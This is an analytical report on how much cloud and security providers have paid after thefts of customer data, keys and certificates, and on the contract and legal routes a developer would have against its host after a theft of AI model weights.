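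Ellerbe dismissed part of Delta's fraud case, but the gross negligence claim, which matters most to the cap, survived. Transportation Today takes the ruling as a sign that the cap will apply, and reports that Ellerbe threw out Delta's most serious claims. That makes the ruling look worse for Delta than it was. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta had already withdrawn two of those claims, for product liability and unfair business practices.

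Blackbaud's insurers first alleged gross negligence in general terms and lost, whereas Delta named one easy precaution that CrowdStrike had skipped. The courts were different, but the contrast suggests that specific allegations help. After a theft, a customer could point to a warning that the provider's managers read and ignored, or a safeguard that they switched off. Such facts are usually in the provider's internal records, which the customer sees only in discovery. The customer may therefore need to survive a motion to dismiss before it can find its best evidence of gross negligence.

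### StakeHound v. Fireblocks

A cryptocurrency key is worth as much as the coins it controls, so the size of the loss is much less open to dispute than usual. In June 2021, StakeHound, a Swiss company that managed customers' ether (the currency of the Ethereum network), sued Fireblocks, an Israeli company that sells key-security technology, in Tel Aviv. StakeHound said it had permanently lost access to 38,178 ether and claimed 245.5 million shekels, about $75 million, according to Orbach (2021), in *Cryptocurrency security company Fireblocks sued for losing $75 million worth of ETH*.

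The withdrawal key was split into four shares, any three of which could move the coins. Aguilar's *StakeHound Sues Fireblocks Over ETH 38K Staking Wound* reports that StakeHound alleged Fireblocks had lost two shares. The remaining two could not move the coins, even though no one had stolen anything. Splitting a key protects against theft because a thief has to steal several shares, but losing a few shares can destroy the asset.

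StakeHound said a Fireblocks employee was to blame for not backing up the shares before someone deleted them. Coincover, a backup company, held some data, but ForkLog's *Lawsuit filed against Fireblocks over alleged loss of 38,178 ETH* describes an allegation that Coincover had received the wrong data and that a confidentiality agreement had kept it from checking.

Fireblocks disputed that it had any duty to keep the shares. According to CTech's *Loss of $75 million in Ether highlights infancy of crypto infrastructure*, it said that StakeHound had generated the keys, stored them outside the Fireblocks platform and ignored its advice to leave a backup with a third party. Depending on whose account is right, Fireblocks was either a software supplier with a careless client or a custodian that lost what it was holding.

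This is also a dispute about shared responsibility, but AWS and Capital One could agree on who controlled the firewall, while StakeHound and Fireblocks disagreed about who had custody. A customer can reduce this risk by having the contract state who creates each key, where every copy is kept and who tests the backups.

No judgment or settlement appears to be public. The case therefore provides a precise claim but no evidence of what a custodian pays.

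### What these claims are worth before trial

A provider deciding whether to settle weighs how much the customer could win, and how likely that is, against the cost of fighting. Most of Blackbaud's customers had too little at stake to sue alone. Of more than 13,000 affected, about 260 asked for reimbursement. Around 400 reserved the right to ask later, but none of those reservations led to a claim. An insurer can now combine dozens of such claims in one complaint, which Law360 notes changes the economics of subrogation.

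Blackbaud spent roughly $2 million on legal fees for the breach in 2025 alone, some of it on the consumer suits, while the insurers want $2.7 million. It may have fought them because paying the first claimants readily could have encouraged other customers to claim. If all 13,000 customers had claimed the $27,000 that Travelers' policyholders averaged, the total would have been about $350 million. That risk has now largely passed, because New York allows six years to sue over a broken contract and the attack was in 2020. Blackbaud should therefore find it easier to settle with the insurers now than when they first sued.

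A provider's costs also depend on the stage of the case. At the end of 2025, when Miller's dismissal still stood, Blackbaud had set aside no money for the insurers' suits. Accounting rules require a reserve only when a loss is probable and the company can estimate it, so the lack of a reserve did not mean Blackbaud expected to pay nothing. Since Seitz's ruling, Blackbaud has faced the cost of discovery involving about a hundred customers. The law firm Shumaker expects the ruling to bring settlement pressure earlier in such cases.

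A credible allegation of gross negligence can change the value of a claim far more than a procedural win. Suppose Delta is certain to recover at least the $10 million cap and has a 10 percent chance of defeating the cap and recovering $500 million. Its claim is then worth $59 million on average before legal costs, almost six times the cap. If the chance is 2 percent, the claim is worth about $20 million. Small changes in the evidence can therefore move a settlement by tens of millions of dollars, which gives both sides reason to spend heavily on litigating gross negligence.

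Marquis's claim against SonicWall will be harder to value until the class actions against Marquis are resolved, because most of the money it wants from SonicWall may be a share of what it pays in those cases. If Marquis settles them for a small amount, its claim will shrink.

The public cases are probably not typical. A provider facing strong evidence and a valuable customer has good reason to settle quietly before anyone files a complaint, so the cases that reach a judge are more likely to involve weak evidence, a broken relationship or a sum too large to concede. Company accounts give only an upper limit on the private payments. Blackbaud's show that its customers together received less than $119 million, and probably far less, because that total includes legal and investigation costs. Snowflake's show only that any indemnity losses were immaterial.

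## Companies that depend on keeping secrets

Some companies sell almost nothing except protection for other people's secrets. RSA supplied tokens for logging in to corporate networks, DigiNotar certified the identity of websites, and LastPass stores passwords. Each suffered a theft, and at least part of the cost to the company is public.

RSA paid because its customers wanted new tokens, and DigiNotar collapsed because browser makers and the Dutch government stopped trusting it. Courts had little to do with either loss. LastPass, like Blackbaud, faced a regulator and class actions, and it has agreed to compensate some users for stolen cryptocurrency.

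### RSA's tokens, 2011

A SecurID token is a small device that displays a new code every minute. The user enters the code with a PIN or password, so a thief who has only the password cannot log in. The token calculates each code from the time and a stored secret number. The customer's login server has a copy of the number and does the same calculation to check the code. Anyone else who has the number can generate valid codes without the token, and then needs only the username and PIN to log in.

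In March 2011 RSA, then the security division of the data-storage company EMC, announced that hackers had stolen information about SecurID. The stolen information included token secrets. RSA testified to Congress that it had discovered the attack in progress and could therefore warn customers quickly. It cited a Verizon study in which 86 percent of victims had learned of a breach from someone else, as Microsoft later did from the State Department.

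Microsoft could replace its signing key on its own servers. RSA had a more expensive problem, because the factory sets the secret number in a hardware token and nobody can change it afterwards. A customer that no longer trusted its tokens had to get new ones and hand them out to its staff.

RSA began helping customers reduce the risk in the first quarter of 2011, but it did not offer widespread token replacement until June. By then hackers had used what they took from RSA in an unsuccessful attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, maintained that the attack revealed no new weakness in SecurID. He still offered replacements to high-risk customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID*. RSA also paid for transaction monitoring, which looks for suspicious activity and can reduce the risk without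 a new token for every user.

EMC took a $66.3 million charge for the wider programme in the second quarter. EMC's *Form 10-Q* (2011), its quarterly report to investors, attributes the expansion to customers' heightened concern after press coverage of attacks on the defence contractor and other well-known organisations. It does not attribute the charge to a court order or a fine. EMC evidently preferred paying for new tokens to leaving its customers worried.

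Press reports gave two figures for the cost. Infosecurity Magazine reported that EMC had spent $66 million, but that figure was a charge, which records an expected expense that may be paid later. Computerworld's *EMC expects RSA breach cost US$81.3 million* used the reserve that EMC held at the end of June for helping customers. That reserve was larger than the quarter's $66.3 million charge, so EMC had probably spent little of the charge by then. The $81.3 million also falls short of the full cost, because it leaves out whatever EMC had already paid to help customers and the cost of strengthening its own systems.

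RSA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sold, allows a better estimate. The second-half figures below are the annual totals in EMC's *Form 10-K* for 2011 minus the first-half figures.

| Period | RSA revenue (millions of dollars) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2010 | 334.8 | 68.4% |
| January to June 2011 | 370.4 | 43.8% |
| July to December 2010 | 394.6 | 70.7% |
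| July to December 2011 | 457.8 | 67.3% |

If RSA had kept its 2010 margin in the first half of 2011, it would have made about $91 million more in gross profit. EMC attributes the fall in margin to the cost of helping customers, so $90 million is a reasonable estimate of that cost. The $66.3 million charge accounts for most of it, and the rest probably belongs to the first quarter. The estimate is about 11 percent of RSA's revenue for the year but less than 3 percent of EMC's pre-tax income. A company of RSA's size without a wealthy parent company would have found it much harder to pay.

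The estimate leaves out the customers' own costs. They had to collect old tokens, issue new ones and help staff who could not log in during the change. RSA's spending reduced these costs but could not eliminate them.

RSA did not obviously lose many customers. Its revenue grew 13.5 percent in 2011, down from 20.4 percent in 2010, and grew faster in the second half of 2011 than in the first. RSA had paused SecurID shipments in the first quarter while it strengthened its systems. Product sales rose less than 2 percent that quarter and 12.5 percent the next, so the pause seems to have delayed more orders than it lost.

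But total revenue is a poor measure of how many SecurID customers stayed. EMC credits the year's growth in product sales to RSA's security management and compliance tools, which are a separate business from SecurID. RSA also bought the network-monitoring company NetWitness that year, which would have added to its sales. Revenue from services is a better measure, and it grew 17.7 percent, partly because existing customers kept paying for support. Even so, some of them could have replaced their tokens with a rival's while still paying for support on another RSA product.

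### DigiNotar's certificates, 2011

When someone visits a website, the browser checks a certificate, a file that confirms whose site it is. A company called a certificate authority signs the file, and each browser comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. An attacker who gets a false certificate from one of these authorities and can redirect a person's internet traffic can pose as the real site without the browser showing a warning.

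DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, learned in July 2011 that hackers had used its systems to issue 531 false certificates, according to Datamation's *DigiNotar Goes Bankrupt after Hack* (2011). The public did not hear about the hack until August.

IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* recounts that the hackers issued a false certificate for Google on 10 July, more than a week before the date DigiNotar gave for first detecting the breach. DigiNotar at first implied that there were only a few false certificates, but a spokesperson then admitted to "several dozen". Browser makers now had reason to stop trusting the company, both because it had issued false certificates and because it did not seem to know how many.

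On 3 September the Dutch government announced that it could not guarantee the security of its own websites and took over DigiNotar's operations. Ten days later Microsoft issued an update for every supported version of Windows that withdrew trust from DigiNotar's certificates. Microsoft's *Security Advisory* (2011) reported active attacks using at least one false certificate. Other browser makers blocked DigiNotar too. Visitors to a website that still used a DigiNotar certificate would have seen a security warning, so the site's owner had to buy one elsewhere.

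The Dutch telecommunications regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's accreditation to issue "qualified" certificates on 14 September. People use these certificates to make legally recognised digital signatures, and the rules for them were much stricter than for ordinary website certificates, as DShield's *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* explains. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, only weeks after the public learned of the hack.

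DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, blamed OPTA's decision for the damage to its investment. Andrew Storms, a security specialist quoted by IT Business, thought the browser makers had the real power. The two explanations largely concern different products, since browser makers ended DigiNotar's business in website certificates and OPTA ended its business in qualified certificates. DigiNotar had also lost the confidence of the Dutch government, its most important customer according to Computable, a Dutch trade publication. Any of these losses alone would have been serious, and the company had no time to recover.

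Another certificate authority, Comodo, survived a similar attack in the same year. *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, a post to a mailing list on certificate security, compares Comodo with DigiNotar. Comodo cancelled all nine of its false certificates within hours, had logs that showed there were no others, and promptly told the major browser makers, who continued to trust it.

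Prompt disclosure and good logs probably helped Comodo, but comparing it with DigiNotar doesn't show how much, because the two cases differed in other ways. The attack on Comodo produced far fewer false certificates. Comodo was also a much larger issuer, so barring it would have broken many more websites. Browser makers could remove DigiNotar with little disruption to their own users outside the Netherlands.

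VASCO, a US company that sold login tokens and other authentication products, had bought DigiNotar only that January. *VASCO Data Security Announces the Acquisition of DigiNotar B.V.* (Lamandé, 2011) gives the price as €10 million, or $12.9 million. After the bankruptcy, VASCO estimated its losses at $3.3 million to $4.8 million and booked $4 million of that in the third quarter. The estimate excluded possible claims against VASCO itself.

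The loss was less than 40 percent of the purchase price. One likely reason is that VASCO had bought some of DigiNotar's assets as well as its shares, and planned to use DigiNotar's technology in its own products. VASCO was also trying to recover part of the price from escrow, where a third party holds money until the parties meet agreed conditions. VASCO's *Form 10-K* for 2011 lists that recovery as uncertain. If VASCO succeeded, DigiNotar's former owners bore some of the loss.

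DigiNotar lost its entire business, but its parent, VASCO, lost about $4 million. A parent company is normally not responsible for a subsidiary's debts, so VASCO's loss was mostly limited to what it had invested. The Dutch government had to keep its services running and find new certificates. Anyone whose private traffic the attackers had read could only claim against a bankrupt company. Bankruptcy is a severe penalty for a company, but it does not compensate the victims and can make compensation impossible.

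Computable describes 2011 as a top year for VASCO, and Softpedia's *DigiNotar technology will be integrated in some of the new products* reports that DigiNotar had been expected to provide only about 2 percent of VASCO's revenue. VASCO also competed with RSA in login tokens, so it may have gained some of the customers that RSA lost, although there is no published count of how many switched. RSA's customers could move to a competitor, which gave EMC a commercial reason to pay for replacements.

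### LastPass's vaults, 2022

LastPass stores each user's passwords in an encrypted file called a vault, which the user opens with a master password. The user's device turns the master password into an encryption key by running it through a scrambling function many times (100,100 by default at the time of the theft). LastPass never receives the master password, and only the encrypted vault goes to its servers, so it cannot read the stored passwords.

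The repeated scrambling slows down a thief, who has to complete all the rounds for every guess at the master password. But a thief with a copy of the vault can keep guessing for years, and LastPass cannot lock the account or detect the guessing. Changing the master password does not help, because the thief's copy still opens with the old one. The user has to change every password inside the vault and, if it holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, move the coins to a new wallet before the thief gets in.

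In 2022 hackers copied vault backups from LastPass's cloud storage. The stolen data covered more than 25 million users, and some of it was unencrypted (Krebs on Security, 2023). The plaintiffs in the US class action say the intruders first entered LastPass's development environment and obtained an access key to the storage (Bloomberg Government, *LastPass Agrees to Reimburse Crypto in Data Breach Settlement*, 2025).

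The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, blamed LastPass for the failure. Its *Penalty Notice* (2025) criticises LastPass for letting employees open their work vaults on personal devices. Some senior employees' work vaults contained the keys needed to decrypt customers' personal data. LastPass also let employees link their work and personal vaults, so that one master password opened both. It finished giving every employee a company-owned device in December 2024, two years after the theft.

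#### The British fine

The ICO proposed a fine of £2,696,745 in May 2025. LastPass objected in writing and at a hearing, and in November the regulator set the fine at £1,228,283, less than half the original figure. That was about 75 pence for each of the 1,631,410 UK customers affected by the theft, and about 8.5 percent of the £14.4 million in revenue that LastPass's UK company reported for 2023. The maximum fine allowed by law was at least £17.5 million.

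The legal basis matters more to cloud providers than the amount. UK data protection law requires appropriate security from both a "controller", which decides how and why to use personal data, and a "processor", which handles the data for someone else. LastPass accepted that it was the controller for personal and family accounts but said it was only a processor for accounts that employers gave their staff. A cloud provider is usually a processor of the personal data its customers store, so it has its own duty to secure that data. The regulator can fine it even though it has no direct relationship with the people whose data it holds.

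#### The stolen cryptocurrency

LastPass users' largest known losses were in cryptocurrency. By September 2023, Taylor Monahan, a manager at the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, and other researchers had linked thefts from more than 150 people. Many of the victims worked in technology and took security seriously, so carelessness was an unlikely explanation. Krebs on Security reported that some experts believed thieves had cracked stolen LastPass vaults.

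A much larger theft followed in January 2024, when someone took about $150 million in cryptocurrency from one victim. The researcher ZachXBT identified the victim as Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. In March 2025 US prosecutors announced that they had seized about $24 million of the proceeds. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that federal agents had reached the same conclusion about LastPass as the researchers.

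Security Affairs' *Feds seized $23 million in crypto stolen using keys from LastPass breaches* reports that the prosecutors' complaint suggests thieves may have used keys from a cracked LastPass vault. The complaint is good evidence but not a court's finding. The prosecutors had to justify seizing the coins but did not have to prove that LastPass was liable.

TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, tracked another $35 million in stolen funds. Thieves took $28 million of it between 2024 and early 2025 and $7 million in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Trace $35m in Stolen Crypto to LastPass Breach*. TRM thought this was probably "only a fraction" of the total. ZachXBT counted $12.38 million taken from LastPass users over two days in December 2024, according to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*. TRM's $28 million may already include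 that sum, so adding the two could count the same thefts twice.

TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* also links the laundering to Russian exchanges. Victims are unlikely to recover coins that have passed through those exchanges, so LastPass is the obvious party to sue.

#### The settlements

LastPass agreed in December 2025 to settle the US class action, while denying wrongdoing. According to the settlement website, an $8.2 million fund covers all users' claims, legal fees and administrative costs. Users can claim $25 each, up to $300 for ordinary documented losses and up to $10,000 for extraordinary ones, and Californians can claim another $100. These amounts can rise or fall with the number of claims.

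The second sum is a pool of up to $16.25 million for stolen cryptocurrency. Each claimant can recover at most $900,000 and must show an independent reviewer that the theft was connected to the breach. If valid claims exceed the pool, everyone receives proportionately less. The court was due to consider final approval on 14 July 2026.

The pool could easily run short. Eighteen claims at the maximum would use nearly all of it, and the coins that TRM traced were worth more than twice the pool. A victim who lost $150 million could recover at most 0.6 percent of the loss. Even without the $24 million that prosecutors seized, that theft was almost eight times as large as the pool.

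Still, the pool is unusual because it pays for what thieves did with the stolen data. Few victims of the Capital One theft could show such a loss. Cryptocurrency thefts leave a public record of the time and amount, so a victim can prove the loss even if its cause is disputed. The maximum payment per person is also far more than any user's subscription fee. If LastPass's terms limited its liability to a year's fees, as cloud contracts do, it agreed to pay some users thousands of times that amount.

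A court has approved a separate US$3 million settlement for Canadian users. They could claim up to C$500 each (Silvestre, 2026, *Canadians have days left to claim up to $500*). With the British fine of about US$1.6 million, LastPass's known bill comes to between $13 million and $29 million if the US settlement took effect. The exact amount depends on how much of the cryptocurrency pool LastPass has to pay. Insurers may cover part of the total, which excludes LastPass's spending on its own investigation, repairs and lawyers.

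The effect on LastPass's sales is harder to determine. The company is private, and the ICO blacked out its worldwide revenue in the published notice. A user can move to another password manager in an afternoon, so some probably left. But leaving would not have protected the vaults already stolen, so those users still had to change all their passwords.

### Coupang's shoppers and Okta's shareholders

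The theft at Coupang, a South Korean online retailer, resembled the theft of Microsoft's key. In 2025 someone used a Coupang signing key to forge logins and reached data on about 33.7 million customer accounts. In December Coupang promised each of those customers vouchers worth 50,000 won. Their total face value was about 1.69 trillion won, or roughly $1.2 billion.

The vouchers would cost Coupang much less than that, because some customers would never use them and Coupang pays less for goods than it charges. Most of each customer's allowance was for Coupang's travel and luxury services, so the vouchers also advertised those services. Microsoft is not known to have offered its victims anything comparable. Coupang's angry shoppers could buy elsewhere, and a privacy regulator could fine the company up to 3 percent of its revenue, whereas Microsoft's main victims were government agencies that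 kept buying its services.

Okta, which runs login systems for other businesses, made its largest public payment after the breaches to investors, paying $60 million to settle a shareholder class action. Hackers had gotten into systems connected with its customer support in 2022 and 2023. Its shares fell about 11 percent on the day it disclosed the second theft.

The $60 million overstates what the thefts cost Okta. The shareholders sued in May 2022, so their suit was not about the 2023 theft. They also accused Okta of misleading them about its purchase of Auth0, another login company, so the 2022 theft accounts for only an unknown part of the money. None of it was for the businesses whose data the hackers had reached.

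### What made these companies pay

| Company | Cost | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | New tokens and monitoring | About $90 million, estimated | Customers, as goods and services |
| DigiNotar | Loss of the business | About $4 million to its parent | Nobody |
| LastPass | British fine | £1.2 million | The state |
| LastPass | US and Canadian settlements | $11 million to $27 million, if approved | Users and their lawyers |
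| Coupang | Vouchers | 1.69 trillion won at face value | Shoppers |
| Okta | Shareholder settlement, only partly about a theft | $60 million | Investors and their lawyers |

Replacing a stolen secret is expensive for the company that held it if every user needs something new from that company. RSA, for example, had to supply new hardware, while Microsoft did not. LastPass could not replace the passwords in its users' vaults, because each one belonged to an account with another company. Users had to change those passwords themselves, and most of the cost never appeared in LastPass's financial statements.

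EMC probably paid because RSA's customers could leave. The need for replacement tokens does not fully explain the decision, since RSA could have charged for them. A theft that forces customers to replace a product also gives them a convenient time to switch suppliers. Tokens from different suppliers did much the same job, so a customer that had to hand out new ones anyway could consider a rival's at little extra cost.

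DigiNotar's customers could leave even more easily, because one website certificate works much like another. They had little choice once browser makers released updates that rejected DigiNotar's certificates. No outside company can make a cloud service unusable for all its customers with a software update, and each customer who left would have to move its own data and programs. Snowflake's customers kept increasing their spending after the 2024 thefts.

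Regulators had very different effects on these companies. OPTA did not fine DigiNotar, but it withdrew the company's accreditation, which closed part of the business at once. The ICO fined LastPass much less than the company agreed to pay its users. The ICO's *Password manager provider fined* (2025) also urged other organisations to restrict access to sensitive systems to specific groups of staff. Blackbaud's settlements with US states were far larger, at more than $56 million including California, so fines can matter when a theft exposes personal data. A theft of something else may not break a privacy law.

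Shareholders generally need a misleading statement to sue over. VASCO's chief executive, T. Kendall Hunt, said on 5 September 2011 that he did not expect the DigiNotar hack to affect VASCO's future revenue significantly. DigiNotar was bankrupt 15 days later. But Hunt had also told investors how small DigiNotar's share of revenue was, and VASCO had a very good year, so an investor would have struggled to show that his statement was misleading.

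## Which routes would be open after a theft of model weights

If thieves copied an AI developer's weights from a provider's systems, the developer would be the main victim. Capital One, AT&T and LastPass mostly compensated members of the public, few of whom would have a claim after a theft of weights. The amount the provider paid would depend largely on its contract with the developer, a single well-funded customer.

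### How weights differ from personal data and keys

Weights are not ordinarily information about an identifiable person. That removes the basis for most consumer class actions and for fines under privacy law.

A privacy fine could still be possible if the stolen model contains personal data. Models can memorise passages of the text they learn from, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A regulator relying on this would have to show that someone could realistically extract personal details from the stolen model. A more likely problem for the provider is that the thieves also copy users' conversations with the model, which would make the usual consumer suits and privacy fines possible again.

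People harmed by the stolen model could sue the provider too. Suppose a criminal gang used the model to attack a hospital that had no contract with the provider. No contractual liability cap would apply, but the hospital would have to persuade a court that the provider owed a duty of care to strangers and should be liable for the gang's crime. It would also have to show that the gang used the stolen model and not one of the capable models that anyone can download.

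Stolen weights are harder to deal with than a stolen key. Microsoft made its stolen signing key useless by revoking it, and RSA's customers could switch to new tokens. A developer cannot revoke weights, because a thief with enough suitable chips can run the copy without contacting the developer or the provider, and training a better model does not disable the stolen one. The provider has nothing to reissue, so it avoids a replacement bill like RSA's, but nobody can repair the developer's loss.

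The stolen copy would lose commercial value over time. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analysts' note on the developer of the Claude models, puts the half-life of a lead on AI benchmarks at six to 12 months. It argues that Anthropic's real advantage is its coding product, Claude Code, which customers have built into their software processes. A thief would get the model but not those customers. A provider's lawyers could use both points to argue for low damages.

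The developer could reply that a rival with the weights saves years of research and can build on them. Even if that is true, it may be hard to turn into a sum that a court will award. The proof would be hardest if the thief was a foreign state that used the model in secret and never sold access to it. As with Storm-0558, the victim would then have little financial damage to point to. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists cyber threats among the China-related risks that Anthropic disclosed before its stock market listing.

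### Two hosting contracts on the public record

US law lets a developer sue whoever steals its trade secrets or knowingly uses them. A provider that merely failed to stop the thief has done neither, so the developer's best claim against it is usually for breach of contract.

Hosting contracts are normally secret, but CoreWeave, a US company that rents out servers with AI chips, has filed redacted copies of two with the SEC. They are its Master Services Agreement with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, and its Master Services Agreement with Meta. Both contracts use a broad term, "Processed Customer Data", for the files a customer stores on the service, which would include model weights.

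| Term | OpenAI's contract | Meta's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General liability cap | Amount redacted | Amount redacted |
| Breach of security duties | Separate cap, amount redacted | Separate cap, amount redacted |
| Breach of confidentiality | No cap | No cap, but a security breach does not count |
| Lost revenue | Excluded, except for breach of confidentiality, gross negligence and a few other cases | Excluded, with no visible exception |
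| Outsiders' claims against the developer over a security breach | CoreWeave covers its share | No express promise to cover them |
| Withholding fees during a dispute | Not allowed | Not allowed |

OpenAI rents bare machines from CoreWeave and runs its own software on them. OpenAI is solely responsible for protecting what it stores there, except to the extent that CoreWeave caused a theft by breaching agreed security standards. CoreWeave must protect OpenAI's data at least as rigorously as its own and keep up with recognised industry standards. An exhibit sets out minimum requirements, but the filed copy of the contract omits its text. If OpenAI wants stricter protection, it can request this as an extra feature and pay CoreWeave's costs plus a margin.

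These terms could defeat a claim at the start. A foreign intelligence service might get past security that met the industry standard, and CoreWeave could then say it had kept its promises. OpenAI would have to find a specific lapse, such as a promised safeguard that CoreWeave had not maintained.

If OpenAI found a breach of its contract with CoreWeave, the amount it could recover would depend on how a court classified the breach. Damages for breaching the security standards fall under a separate cap and exclude lost revenue, while damages for breaching confidentiality are uncapped and can include it. The contract requires CoreWeave to protect OpenAI's confidential information from third parties at least as carefully as it protects its own most important secrets. OpenAI would argue that a theft of weights through CoreWeave's systems breached both duties.

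CoreWeave would have two good answers to a claim that the theft breached confidentiality. First, if every theft counted as such a breach, the separate cap for security failures would have almost no purpose. Second, CoreWeave could argue that OpenAI never disclosed the weights to it, since the contract largely forbids CoreWeave from looking at stored files.

OpenAI's best reply relies on a sentence near the end of the liability section, which counts as direct damages any loss from an unauthorised disclosure of Processed Customer Data that results from a breach of the confidentiality section. That sentence would make little sense if the confidentiality section did not protect stored files. OpenAI's reading is at least arguable, and a great deal of money would depend on the dispute, because liability is capped under only one of the two readings. The contract also expressly removes the cap for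 gross negligence.

Meta's contract with CoreWeave rules out this argument. It defines Meta's confidential information to include its stored data, which would help Meta, but then provides that a breach of the privacy or security sections is not a breach of confidentiality. A theft of Meta's weights through a CoreWeave security failure would therefore fall under the cap, although a redacted passage just before that provision could contain a further exception.

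The two contracts also treat claims by outsiders differently. If the hospital in the earlier example sued OpenAI over an attack that used OpenAI's stolen model, CoreWeave would have to cover the part of the liability that its own security failure had caused, up to the separate cap. Meta's contract requires CoreWeave to cover only claims that its service infringed someone else's intellectual property or contractual rights. Under AWS's and Snowflake's standard terms, the customer promises to cover certain outside claims against the provider.

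These differences make it risky to guess at other providers' terms. Anthropic's hosting contracts are worth far more than CoreWeave's with OpenAI, but their liability terms do not appear to be public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) covers the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October. They include a chip lease and financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, all heavily redacted, but Rijo's list contains no cloud hosting contract.

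Even less is public about OpenAI's largest deals. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of contracts for AI computing power, includes OpenAI commitments of $250 billion to Microsoft and about $300 billion to Oracle. OpenAI publishes no filings of its own, and most of its contract value has no disclosed cancellation terms.

### Insurers

An insurer that compensated the developer could sue the provider by subrogation, subject to the same caps and exclusions. This route is likely to be narrow because there may be little insurance. Cyber policies commonly pay for investigation and recovery but exclude the value of stolen trade secrets. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.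 That warning covers much more than theft, but it suggests that a developer would bear most of a very large loss itself, and that the developer, rather than an insurer, would bring any suit against the provider.

### The developer's need for computing capacity

A developer that sues its cloud provider is suing a company whose machines it uses every day. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, out of $17.0 billion in revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, Amazon $110 billion by April 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion by June 2033. It owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity.

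Amazon and Google also help Anthropic sell its models and raise money. Sales through the three companies' cloud marketplaces produced about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) explains that Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in financing as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones, and Google up to $20 billion on other conditions. A developer in this position has strong reasons to keep a dispute with its cloud providers out of court.

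The provider could not cut off a customer just for suing, at least under a contract like OpenAI's. CoreWeave can suspend OpenAI's service only in a few listed situations, such as a court order or undisputed unpaid fees. It must also keep providing the service for a period after either side ends the contract. Meta's contract gives CoreWeave more freedom, including the right to limit the service temporarily to protect its network.

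The provider has more power over the developer's future supply of chips, which are scarce, because it decides who gets new ones first and at what price. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own needs, or those of rival developers, ahead of Anthropic's. The warning isn't about lawsuits, but a suit would give a provider another reason to favor those other needs.

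The provider depends on the developer too. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment makes up about 19 percent of the $578 billion in contracted business that AWS has not yet delivered. Anthropic can end the Amazon agreement if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to remedy the breach. After a theft, Anthropic could argue that nothing can remedy the copying of its weights. Amazon would reply that it had remedied the breach by fixing the flaw that let the thieves in. If Anthropic won that argument, Amazon's lost future revenue could easily exceed any damages.

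A threat to leave is credible only if Anthropic has somewhere else to go, and it would have to find equivalent capacity at short notice while other large developers are also buying all they can. Anthropic would probably do better to stay and ask for something in return, such as lower prices or earlier access to new chips. Its dependence on the provider's capacity therefore seems more likely to keep compensation private than to prevent it. Accounts and court records might never show it, just as they do not show whether Microsoft or Snowflake compensated particular customers.

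Amazon and Google could not use their shares to stop a suit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by business partners. It also lists the co-founders' company as holding 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

### Proving where the copy was made

A developer that decided to sue might not know which provider to sue, because large developers run the same model on several companies' machines. Anthropic buys capacity from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary, among others. The list of suppliers is itself hard to compile from outside. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 business ties, only four of which both sides named. The prospectus does not name Akamai, although Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion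 to that company.

Some suppliers may not hold Anthropic's most valuable weights, but those that do have identical copies, and nothing in a stolen file shows which machine it came from. Anthropic also has copies on its own systems, and its own staff could have leaked one. In a civil case, Anthropic must show that its account is more likely than not to be true. If three suppliers and Anthropic itself are equally plausible sources, a claim against any one supplier fails.

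A developer could prepare for a theft by making a different set of tiny changes to each provider's copy of the weights, too small to affect the model's performance, so that a recovered copy would show which provider it came from. This works only if the developer obtains the stolen weights, which may never happen if the thief keeps them on private machines or sells only access to the model's answers.

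Otherwise the evidence has to come from logs, many of which the provider holds. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave deals with this better than most. CoreWeave must notify OpenAI of a breach without undue delay, preserve all related records and cooperate fully in the investigation. OpenAI may also test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses. Meta is also entitled to information, but part of that right depends on its duties under data protection law, which may not apply to weights.

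CoreWeave would still lead the investigation of its own systems, and it would have an obvious interest in the result. A provider may also fail to find the cause even when it tries. Microsoft still does not know how its signing key got out, but it was blamed anyway because everyone knew the key was Microsoft's. If no one could establish how model weights got out, the provider could have a complete defence.

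### Who must report a theft, and who can be fined

California, New York and the EU all have laws on the most powerful AI models that require the developer, rather than the company hosting its weights, to report a theft.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. A theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report a purely commercial theft. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both states can fine a large developer that fails to comply, but neither law provides for fining a host over a customer's model.

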